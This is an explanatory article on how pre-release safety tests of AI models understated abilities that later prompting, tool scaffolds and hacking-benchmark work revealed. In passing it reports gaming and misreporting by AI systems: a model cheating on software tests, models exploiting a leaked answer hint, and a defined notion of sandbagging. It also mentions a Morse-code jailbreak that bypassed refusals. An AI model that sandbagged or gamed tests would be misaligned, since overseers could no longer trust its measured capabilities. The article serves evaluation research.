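# AI capabilities discovered after release that pre-release tests had understated

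## What pre-release tests measure and what counts as a later discovery

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer system. The developer runs these pre-release tests (many sources write "pre-deployment evaluations") itself or commissions outsiders to run them. It then reports the results and its safety ratings in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release.

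People outside the test teams have repeatedly shown that released models can do more than their system cards suggested. With better instructions, tools, more attempts or a little further training, the models did things they had failed to do in testing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by an international group of scientists, says more generally that unexpected abilities often come to light only after deployment, and that current tests cannot yet rule out a particular harmful ability.

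### The parts of a test

Testers cannot directly check whether a model would help a terrorist release a pathogen, so they use tasks that stand in for the danger. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three methods common among its members. Developers compare the new model's scores with those of an older model they already consider safe. They test for a "bottleneck", a skill such as wet-lab technique that experts believe is holding attackers back. Or they simulate part of the attack, have novices work through it with and without the model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Simulations take far more time and expertise than question sets but give better evidence about the real danger.

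For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of whether the model, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, could help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI assumes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack, so for a test called TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves. For each procedure, they wrote three questions about an experiment that an error had spoiled, 156 in all. Twelve independent experts took the test. OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as its "indicative threshold", above which the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Astra scored 48.44%.

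The other three tests follow the same pattern:

| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (errors in published procedures) | 108 | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Experts' consensus answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
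| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 PhD experts | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column shows what the score would be if every refusal counted as a success. OpenAI calculates this because it trains its models to refuse some questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal normally earns no credit even if the model could have answered correctly. On the tacit-knowledge test, counting refusals as successes raises Astra's score from well below the threshold to well above it.

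OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, with three of the four results above their thresholds. High and Critical are the company's two capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires those safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores with other evidence and may ask for deeper study, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

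A question set needs little besides the model. When the model has to act, the scaffold and the inference budget also matter. The scaffold (some sources say "harness") is the program that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of actions. The inference budget is the computation the model may use on the task, counted in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), time or money. In one biological design test, Astra worked with Python and web search. It received 5,000 variants of a virus shell with laboratory measurements and had to predict how well another 1,100 would package. Its predictions reached a rank correlation of 0.528 with the real measurements, where 1 is a perfect ordering. OpenAI had provisionally set the threshold at 0.600.

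Testers may also give a model several attempts at each task. In ExploitBench, a hacking test built on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, OpenAI pooled Astra's achievements across five attempts at each flaw. A common measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 10% chance becomes 41% over five attempts and 65% over ten. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

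The wording of a published conclusion also affects whether a later demonstration can contradict it. On August 7, 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in hacking. The September 3 system card states that Astra does reach that level, and that it does not reach High in AI self-improvement. A later demonstration could contradict the conclusion about self-improvement, but could hardly contradict the August statement that Critical hacking ability could not be ruled out.

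### Capability, elicitation and bounds

Capability means what a model can do when someone competently tries to get it to do it, while propensity means what it tends to do unprompted. A model that writes a working exploit once an engineer has given it a debugger has that capability, and its propensity is how often it attacks systems that nobody asked it to attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recounts that Shevlane and colleagues made this distinction in 2023 by separating tests of dangerous capabilities from tests of the tendency to use them harmfully.

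Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, for instance by rewriting the prompt, adding a code interpreter or allowing ten attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test measured and the ability the same model shows with better elicitation. If a model solves 40% of a task set from a bare prompt and 60% with tools, the gap is 20 points. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academics report on AI models, calls a capability claim without its elicitation conditions "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The wording is strong, but measured ability does depend on those conditions. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, lists prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise among the factors that substantially change a model's performance.

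Evaluators try several kinds of elicitation because a model can fail a test for several reasons. The prompt may be poor or a tool may be broken, which the tester can fix. The model may be refusing, in which case a version with less safety training will better show what it can do. It may lack a skill that some attackers could supply in some settings, or it may have reached a real limit. A tester who only rewrites prompts cannot tell a broken tool from a missing skill. The Frontier Model Forum adds that elicitation effort should match what the relevant attacker could manage, and that techniques improve quickly after release, so an ability out of reach at launch may become accessible months later.

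*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, found that developers' policies broadly share an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities, with tests during training and before and after deployment. OpenAI says it will test with its highest-capability settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. It will also consider fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) where it plans to release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It is harder to establish whether such efforts are enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% on this criterion. The developer listed prompts, fine-tuning and tools as methods but gave no evidence that these would match the efforts of real attackers.

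Several related terms recur in the literature:

- A post-training enhancement is any improvement made to a model after its main training run, such as a tool, a prompt, a scaffold or fine-tuning. Researchers sometimes express its effect as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score as much.
- Sandbagging is a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, for instance when it answers wrongly questions that it could answer correctly.
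- A safety margin is the distance that a developer keeps between a tested score and a threshold, to allow for later elicitation. A developer might act at 50% when the real worry begins at 60%.

A lower bound is a level that a model is known to reach. If Astra answers 48% of a question set correctly, it can do at least that. An upper bound is a level that a model is known not to exceed, such as 60% if there is good evidence that no method will get it past that score. OpenAI describes its evaluations of Astra as a lower bound on what the model might do. It also calls the refusal-adjusted scores "a conservative upper bound", but they account only for refusals, not for what a better prompt or a longer run would add. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish every capability result as a lower bound, with the elicitation conditions attached. But a decision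 to release a model requires assurance about what it cannot do. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objected that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". Whether a test can do that is disputed.

### What makes a fair case of understatement

A model may be able to do more than a lower bound shows, but the bound is not evidence that it can. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about gaps in testing, which create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a hidden dangerous capability. To show that a test understated a model's ability, someone has to produce a higher result, and four conditions make the comparison fair.

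A later result counts as a discovery only if it comes from the same model, not an update under the same name, and from the same task or a comparable one. It must be higher than the pre-release result by more than the ordinary variation between testers, and the developer must have given a figure or conclusion to compare it with.

Astra's virology scores show why the variation between testers matters. OpenAI reports 55.78% on the troubleshooting questions, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the questions, tested a pre-release version and reports 57.8% on its Virology Capabilities Test, excluding questions the model refused. These scores span more than seven points, even though no one had yet tried a new technique.

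Cases that meet the conditions differ in what they overturn. Some show only that a published score was too low. For example, if a researcher built a better scaffold and raised Astra's ProtocolQA score from 41% to 60%, the model would pass the 54% threshold. But OpenAI had already rated Astra High, so its safeguards would not change.

Other later discoveries undermine a safety conclusion. OpenAI decided that Astra did not need to be classified as Critical in biology because it scored below the threshold on all four of OpenAI's current design tests, including the virus-shell test. If a user got the same model to score well above those thresholds, OpenAI's stated reason would no longer hold, even if the model's real danger remained debatable. A five-point gain that crosses a threshold can therefore matter more to such a decision than a thirty-point gain that stays far below it.

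The remaining cases concern an ability that nobody had tested. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so if one of its later models were found to be unusually persuasive, there might be no score in that framework to compare the finding with. Such a finding is evidence about whether the developer chose the right things to measure. The fourth condition is then hard to meet, because the finding can be compared only with a general assurance about the model or with the list of tests that the developer ran. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a model that fails a test of one bottleneck may still help an attacker in ways that no one evaluated.

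The discovery that a model's safeguards can be broken counts as an understated capability if the developer's test had recorded the model's refusals as inability. Otherwise it is a finding about safeguards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a system that was found, only after its release, to consistently give instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. The model must already have had the knowledge to answer, so the surprise was presumably that its refusals failed.

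### Results that only look like discoveries

The easiest mistake is to count a change of checkpoint as a later discovery. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and developers do not always release the one they tested. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, readers noticed that some safety-test results were lower than the earlier preview's. thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who explained that the company had run those tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. A user who got better results from the released o1 had not uncovered a hidden capability, but people who relied on the system card were still misled. Comparisons over time have a similar problem. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the values published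 at launch.

Leaked answers can also inflate a result. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that some of the historical flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and broke in through that. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Answers can also leak through the test environment. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, some interim versions of the model inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that each set held exactly one correct answer. Claims of later discoveries need to be checked for leaks too, because a scaffold with web search can look up answers published since the model was trained, even though a model with unchanged weights cannot have memorised them.

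Scoring rules can change a result more than any prompt can. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considers neither figure reliable. Smaller changes are easier to miss. Between the system cards for Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed its ExploitBench metric and its test infrastructure, which it says raised scores slightly.

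Outside groups and developers both have incentives that can affect these figures. A company that sells a scaffold gains from announcing that its product doubles a famous model's score, and a security firm gains from an alarming demonstration. Such a claim deserves more weight when the firm publishes its prompts, budget and failed runs, and when someone without a stake has repeated the result. Roon defended the o1 card by saying that the safety tests serve more to certify that a model is not dangerous than to show off what it can do. If so, a developer has less reason to seek a high score in a safety test than in a launch announcement, and some of the gap between the two scores may be unrelated to what outsiders discover.

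## Better prompts

A prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers. A tester can rewrite it in minutes without changing the model's weights, so any gain in performance is part of the elicitation gap unless the new prompt gives away the answer.

### Solved examples

The simplest test, called zero-shot prompting, gives the model only a question. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few solved examples before the question so that the model can pick up the form of the task. OpenAI tried both on GPT-3, the large language model it announced in 2020. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores also rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did, so leaving out the examples lowered scores more on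 larger models.

Solved examples helped less with arithmetic. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested a later version of GPT-3 on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. The model solved 10.4% with no examples and 15.6% with either two or eight. A tester could easily have taken 15.6% for the model's limit.

### Written steps

The plateau came from the kind of example used in the prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) kept the solved examples but added the working to each answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. A standard prompt gives only the answer, 11. The new prompt first shows that two cans hold six balls and that five plus six makes 11.

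Wei and colleagues then asked the model about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. Given the standard prompt, the model wrongly answered 27. Given the prompt with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. They call the written steps a "chain of thought".

The steps help because a language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. To answer the apple question without steps, the model has to do both calculations while producing a single number. If it writes "23 − 20 = 3" first, the 3 becomes part of the text it works from, and only 3 + 6 remains. A harder problem gets more steps and therefore more computation.

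Wei and colleagues tested this explanation against others using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). LaMDA solved 6.5% of GSM8K after standard examples and 14.3% after examples that showed the reasoning steps. It solved 6.4% when a row of dots replaced the steps in the examples, which gave it extra computation but nothing useful to read. It solved 6.1% when the steps came after the answer, so the steps do more than remind the model of relevant facts. It solved 5.4% when the examples showed only an equation. The gain therefore seems to depend on having the reasoning in words before the answer.

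Stronger models gained far more. On GSM8K, PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion parameters, went from 17.9% to 56.9%, and OpenAI's Codex went from 19.7% to 63.1%. PaLM, given only eight handwritten examples, slightly beat the previous best of 55%, which other researchers had reached by training GPT-3 on such problems and adding a second model to check its answers.

Not every model or task benefited. The smallest PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 4.9% to 4.1% on GSM8K because small models tended to write fluent but illogical steps. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% on one-step problems with either prompt. On a set of commonsense questions, GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5%. A tester who tried the technique only on a small model or an easy test would have had good reason to abandon it, and would have missed a 39-point gain on a large model and a hard test.

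The skill of the person writing the prompt mattered too. Three of the researchers each wrote worked examples for a task in which the model had to track whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or had not flipped it. LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's, compared with about 50% with the standard prompt. In a preliminary trial, two of the researchers could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but the model solved the task perfectly with a third researcher's prompt. If only the first two had worked on it, they might have reported that the model lacked the ability.

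Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound" on what large models can do. They asked which other prompts might extend the range, and an answer came within four months.

### A single sentence

Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then fed that reasoning back with a request for the final answer. They compared several prompts on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems, using text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

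| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with written steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt greatly raised arithmetic scores in several models, including PaLM and the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced two years earlier. The sentence contains no information about arithmetic, so the ability must have been in the models already. This is a fair example of an ability that earlier tests had missed, although it changed researchers' view of language models and not a safety rating. With ordinary prompts, arithmetic scores had hardly improved as models grew, which suggested that size did not help, but the scores rose steeply with size when models wrote out their steps.

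Small changes in wording had large effects. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as no phrase. The best phrase scored 61 points higher than no phrase. The researchers chose it using the same problems on which they reported its score, which inflates the score slightly, but luck in the choice cannot explain a gain that large.

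A gap can also look large because the first test was faulty. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt seemed to raise a model's accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when the researchers changed only the closing words that asked for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without writing any reasoning. The phrase itself therefore added almost nothing. Guessing would score about half, so the 12.7% was probably due more to answers in the wrong form than to wrong answers.

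### Medprompt

GSM8K tests grade-school arithmetic. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked whether better prompts could also draw out specialist knowledge. Several of them, working at Microsoft, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on medical exams soon after its release in March 2023, using deliberately simple prompts. With five fixed examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra training on medical questions, scored 86.5%.

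The new method, Medprompt, has three parts. For each exam question, a program finds the five most similar questions in a separate training set and uses them as examples. GPT-4 writes the reasoning for those examples, and the program discards any example whose reasoning leads to the wrong answer. Finally, GPT-4 answers the exam question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer. With all three parts, GPT-4 scored 90.2%, and with more examples and 11 answers per question it reached 90.6%.

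Written reasoning added the most, 3.4 points, and the examples and the vote added 2.2 points each, though these shares depend on the order in which the researchers introduced the parts. With five fixed examples and no vote, GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples used reasoning it had written itself and 83.8% when they used reasoning that clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2.

GPT-4 scored 86.9% with a better-written prompt alone, which brought it level with the specially trained Med-PaLM 2. That score excludes Medprompt's vote, which is a form of repeated sampling, and its matched examples, which require a stock of questions with known answers. Adding those parts took GPT-4 clearly past Med-PaLM 2. Medprompt used five calls per question and Med-PaLM 2 used as many as 44, so GPT-4 did not have an advantage in computing effort.

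Nori and colleagues report the best results to date on all nine medical test sets they used, though some margins were small. On PubMedQA, GPT-4 scored 82.0% against Med-PaLM 2's 81.8%, a difference of one question in 500, and the two tied on the professional medicine questions. To check whether they had tailored the prompt to the test, the researchers set aside a fifth of the questions until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those and 90.6% on the rest. Medprompt also added an average of 7.3 points over a bare prompt in other fields, including law and accounting. The researchers could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen some exam questions in training, and they warn that multiple-choice scores don't show how the model would perform in a clinic.

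Eight months after the first GPT-4 test, better prompts had raised the model's score by nearly nine points. This required no access to the model's weights and no medical expert to write the prompts.

### What prompts still add

Developers now train models to do much of what users once requested with these prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how fine-tuning for written reasoning has made the technique work in smaller models, and how developers can transfer the skill from a large model to one with a tiny fraction of its parameters. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, whether or not the user asks for steps. A tester who adds "Let's think step by step" is mostly requesting what the model would do anyway, so the prompt is unlikely to produce the gains it did in 2022.

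It is less clear how much a good prompt still adds. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends telling current models to "think hard" because this gave more consistent results than letting the model choose its own effort. That is a practical impression, not a controlled measurement. If it holds, prompts still matter, but mainly because they affect how much reasoning a model does. Testers can often control that more reliably through a setting, and OpenAI has promised to test at its highest-capability settings, which addresses this.

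The same guide cites Liu and colleagues (2025) as evidence that step-by-step reasoning can lower scores. On some tasks from cognitive psychology, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was up to 36.3% lower than that of GPT-4o. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the reasoning. Still, it is consistent with the 2022 commonsense results, in which GPT-3 did worse with written steps. To find a model's best score, testers may therefore need to try a task with long reasoning and with little, and keep the better result.

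Formatting also continues to affect results. *Frontier Lag* cites work on mathematical reasoning by Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in which the ranking of the leading models changed with the prompt format, the random seed and the hardware.

### Weak elicitation in academic studies

Later evaluators can understate a model's ability as easily as its developer can. *Frontier Lag*, by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, measured how often academic papers test old models or leave out how they tested them. The two researchers searched OpenAlex, an open index of research publications, and found 112,303 records for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026. A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It also extracted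 details from the full text of 4,766 of them. The researchers coded a sample by hand to check its judgments.

The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. On this index, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time, which is about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. In early 2026, the strongest model a paper tested was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024.

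The 10.45 figure depends heavily on assumed dates. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of their experiments, and Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the others ran theirs 180 days before publication. For the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Under other assumptions about the delay, the overall figure stayed positive but ranged from 3.83 to 14.84.

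These figures also do not measure an elicitation gap. A paper that tests GPT-4o competently describes GPT-4o fairly, even if a newer model would do better. Readers err when they apply the result to AI in general, and an estimated 52.5% of abstracts encourage this mistake by stating their conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class.

The audit's evidence on elicitation comes from what the papers disclosed. Among full-text papers on models that could reason at length, only 21.2% stated whether that mode was on. While 71.9% described their prompting strategy, 5.6% of those testing models that could use tools stated whether the models had access to tools. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (about 1.2%) reported every setting that applied. A researcher may have used the best settings without mentioning them, so missing information does not prove weak testing.

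Modest losses could compound. If nine settings each independently cut a model's performance by 10%, it would retain 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor also build an example from published coding scores, in which nine downgrades reduce a result of 80.8% to 9.9%. The example is only an illustration, because six of the downgrades are estimates and the three measured ones also involve a change of model.

The audit did not rerun any of the studies, so it cannot show how many reported failures a better test would reverse. The researchers had predicted that papers with negative conclusions about AI would test models further behind the best available than papers with positive ones, but the estimated difference was −0.29 index points, slightly in the opposite direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

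## Tools and agent programs, with hacking tests as the main case

A better prompt changes only the text that a model starts from. A person looking for flaws in software runs the program, sees what happens and tries again. A model can do the same only if its scaffold allows it. Hacking tests are useful for measuring what a scaffold adds because success is easy to check by seeing whether the target program crashes.

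### Naptime

In April 2024, Meta published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a collection of security tests for language models. One test measured whether a model could exploit flaws in programs of about 100 lines. Bhatt and colleagues generated the programs automatically, so a model was unlikely to have memorised the answers. Most models failed to solve the tasks completely, and the paper concluded that more research was needed before models could write exploits on their own.

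Glazunov and Brand (2024), who search for software flaws at Google's Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult because its format imposed conditions that human researchers do not face. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with only one input that would make the program fail, so it could not write out its reasoning. It also could not run the program or learn that a guess had nearly worked.

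The Naptime scaffold gives the model four tools. A code browser shows the source of any function and the places that use it. A Python interpreter does exact calculations, which language models often get wrong on their own. A debugger runs the program on an input the model chooses and lets the model inspect the program's state during the run. A reporting tool lets the model claim success or give up, and a separate program automatically checks any claim of success.

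The model can reason at length and take up to 16 steps in each attempt. Naptime also starts several independent attempts, because Glazunov and Brand found that a model rarely explored several ideas well in a single attempt.

They first repeated Meta's original test, then ran the same tasks in Naptime. In the buffer-overflow tasks, the model had to exploit a memory flaw to make a program print a score that normal use could never produce. Full marks on every task would give an overall score of 1.00.

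| Model | Bare answer, 1 attempt | Bare answer, 10 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Meta's paper had scored GPT-4 Turbo at 0.05. Most of the model's gain came from the Naptime scaffold, since a single attempt with it scored 0.71 and ten attempts without it scored only 0.12. Extra attempts without tools earned at most half marks, which a model could get by happening to produce an input of the right length. Glazunov and Brand expected scores without tools to level off at about 0.50 however many attempts the model made. The experiment does not show how much of the scaffold's effect came from the debugger and how much from the freedom to reason or the automatic checks.

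Weaker models gained little from Naptime, which requires a model to request the source, write valid Python, run the target and report the result without a mistake. GPT-3.5 Turbo seldom managed this. The wording of the task also held back the smaller models. Meta's prompt left out that the model needed to exploit a flaw, and when Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over 20 attempts.

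In the other group of tasks, called advanced memory corruption, the model only had to crash the program. Glazunov and Brand report that the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but part of that rise did not come from the model's tools. They had added a program that detects memory errors more consistently, which alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on the bare-answer test from 0.16 to 0.32. They also found that many of the generated programs had an easy way to cause a crash that Meta had not intended. With that shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 in 20 bare attempts and 0.55 in 20 attempts with Naptime, a real gain but much smaller than the reported rise in the top score.

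Naptime meets the conditions for a fair comparison fairly well, because it used the same models and tasks. It corrects Meta's general judgement about language models, not a pre-release rating of GPT-4 Turbo, which Meta had not developed. Glazunov and Brand also warned against reading too much into their result. Each test program was certain to contain a flaw, and the model always had the information needed to reach it, whereas in a large real system much of the work is deciding where to look. They thought models would have to improve substantially before they made a difference to security researchers' daily work.

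Models have since made much of that progress. Irregular, a security company that works with developers to test their models, now tests them on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's model solved 19 of 197 such challenges in 2026. Irregular reports the success rate of the best-performing scaffold, which reduces the risk of understating a model's abilities because of one poor scaffold.

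### A school-level hacking benchmark

Many hacking tests use "capture the flag" (CTF) challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. *InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 such tasks from picoCTF, a practice site at secondary-school level. In March 2024, Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 1.0 on 81 of them in a study of dangerous capabilities, and it solved 24, or about 30%.

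Nine months later, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported solving 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%. Comparing the two figures overstates the elicitation gap because Palisade used OpenAI models released after Gemini 1.0, GPT-4o for most of the work and o1-preview for planning. The task lists also differ slightly. Both teams dropped 15 tasks that needed missing internet resources, required vision or had a broken answer, and DeepMind dropped seven more.

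Palisade's other runs allow a fairer comparison, with one model on one list of tasks:

| Set-up | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original scaffold, 1 attempt | 26 |
| GPT-4o, original scaffold, 10 attempts | 43 |
| GPT-4o, Palisade's scaffold, 5 attempts | 79 |
| The same, with o1-preview writing the plan | 81 |

GPT-4o therefore solved 36 more tasks in the new scaffold than in the old one, with half as many attempts.

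Palisade made ordinary changes to the original scaffold, which allowed ten actions, showed the model only its last five actions and their results, and cut each result to 500 characters. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it. Palisade kept the full history, allowed 30 turns, and installed the software that the model had been trying to use. It also required the model to write down its reasoning before each action, make a plan partway through, and issue commands in a fixed format that the scaffold could read reliably.

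The researchers then took their best version and changed one feature at a time. It solved 78 tasks without the extra software, 78 without the planning step, and 77 with only ten turns. With the old way of reading commands, it solved eight fewer than the best version. Each loss was much smaller than the full gain, so the improvements probably overlapped, and each could partly make up for the absence of another. With the much smaller GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o, the scaffold still solved 71.

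Turtayev and colleagues suspected that the models had seen some answers in training. When they asked an agent to submit flags without working on the tasks, it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which suggested to the researchers that the tasks were easy. Another time, an agent turned to a web address that belonged to a different task. The researchers concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark. Without those nine tasks, GPT-4o would still have solved at least 70 of the remaining 76, so memorised answers cannot explain most of the gain.

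The result shows that the 29% score understated what language models could do on these tasks, though it is weak evidence about professional hacking. Palisade recommended harder tests for future work on risk. Researchers still use the benchmark for weaker systems. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) applies it to small models that people can run on their own machines.

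### GPT-5 and XBOW

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company reported that the main reasoning version performed about as well as its predecessor, o3, on hacking tests. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 models did not reach its High threshold.

OpenAI had used its own scaffold. For more than 100 public CTF challenges, the model worked on a Linux machine with common hacking tools installed. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and judged whether it was solved based on 12 attempts. It also used five "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to plan and complete a whole operation. GPT-5 tried each range 30 times unaided and solved none. With hints that amounted to a rough plan, it occasionally solved two of the easier ones.

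Some of these results suggest that the tests had not reached GPT-5's limit. The smaller GPT-5 mini solved one range twice without help. With hints, it was also the first model to solve a simulated online shop, the hardest range it completed. OpenAI thought GPT-5 mini probably did better because GPT-5 usually stopped sooner. A different scaffold might have kept GPT-5 working longer.

Pattern Labs, an outside company that OpenAI had asked to test GPT-5, had also found more improvement than the comparison with o3 implied. It gave the model up to 50 turns per challenge and used methods intended to bring out its full ability. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The challenges it solved included several that o3 had failed. Because GPT-5 failed all the hard ones, Pattern Labs concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled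 attacker.

OpenAI warned that its CTF scores "likely represent lower bounds on model capability" because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially.

Eight days after GPT-5's release, de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, claimed to have found hacking ability that pre-release tests had understated. Their company, XBOW, sells an automated system for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. The system includes tools designed for language models, separate agents for different kinds of flaw, and a coordinator that directs them. On XBOW's internal benchmark, the pass rate rose from 55% to 79% when GPT-5 replaced the previous models. When XBOW repeated a short demonstration on real targets, the system broke into nearly twice as many as before.

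The 55% comes from a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini running in the same XBOW system, not from GPT-5 without the scaffold. The jump to 79% therefore shows that GPT-5 was better than that combination at XBOW's tasks, whereas OpenAI had compared GPT-5 with o3 on different tasks. De Moor and Ziegler say o3 had been of little use in their system, which fits their view that GPT-5 was a bigger step than OpenAI's figures suggested. Measuring the elicitation gap would require running GPT-5 on OpenAI's ranges with and without XBOW's scaffold.

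The benchmark is also private, so outsiders cannot check whether its tasks favour XBOW's tools. XBOW sells the scaffold it was testing. "Doubling" describes the short live demonstration better than the benchmark, where the gain was a factor of about 1.4.

XBOW's figures for GPT-5 also differ between reports. In April 2026, Ziegler (2026) reported in *GPT-5.5* that GPT-5 missed 40% of the known vulnerabilities in the company's benchmark, so it found 60%, not the 79% reported earlier. The tasks, scoring or scaffold must have differed between the two reports. GPT-5.5, a successor released that month, missed only 10%. It also did better without a target's source code than GPT-5 did with it, so at XBOW a newer model could matter more than access to source code.

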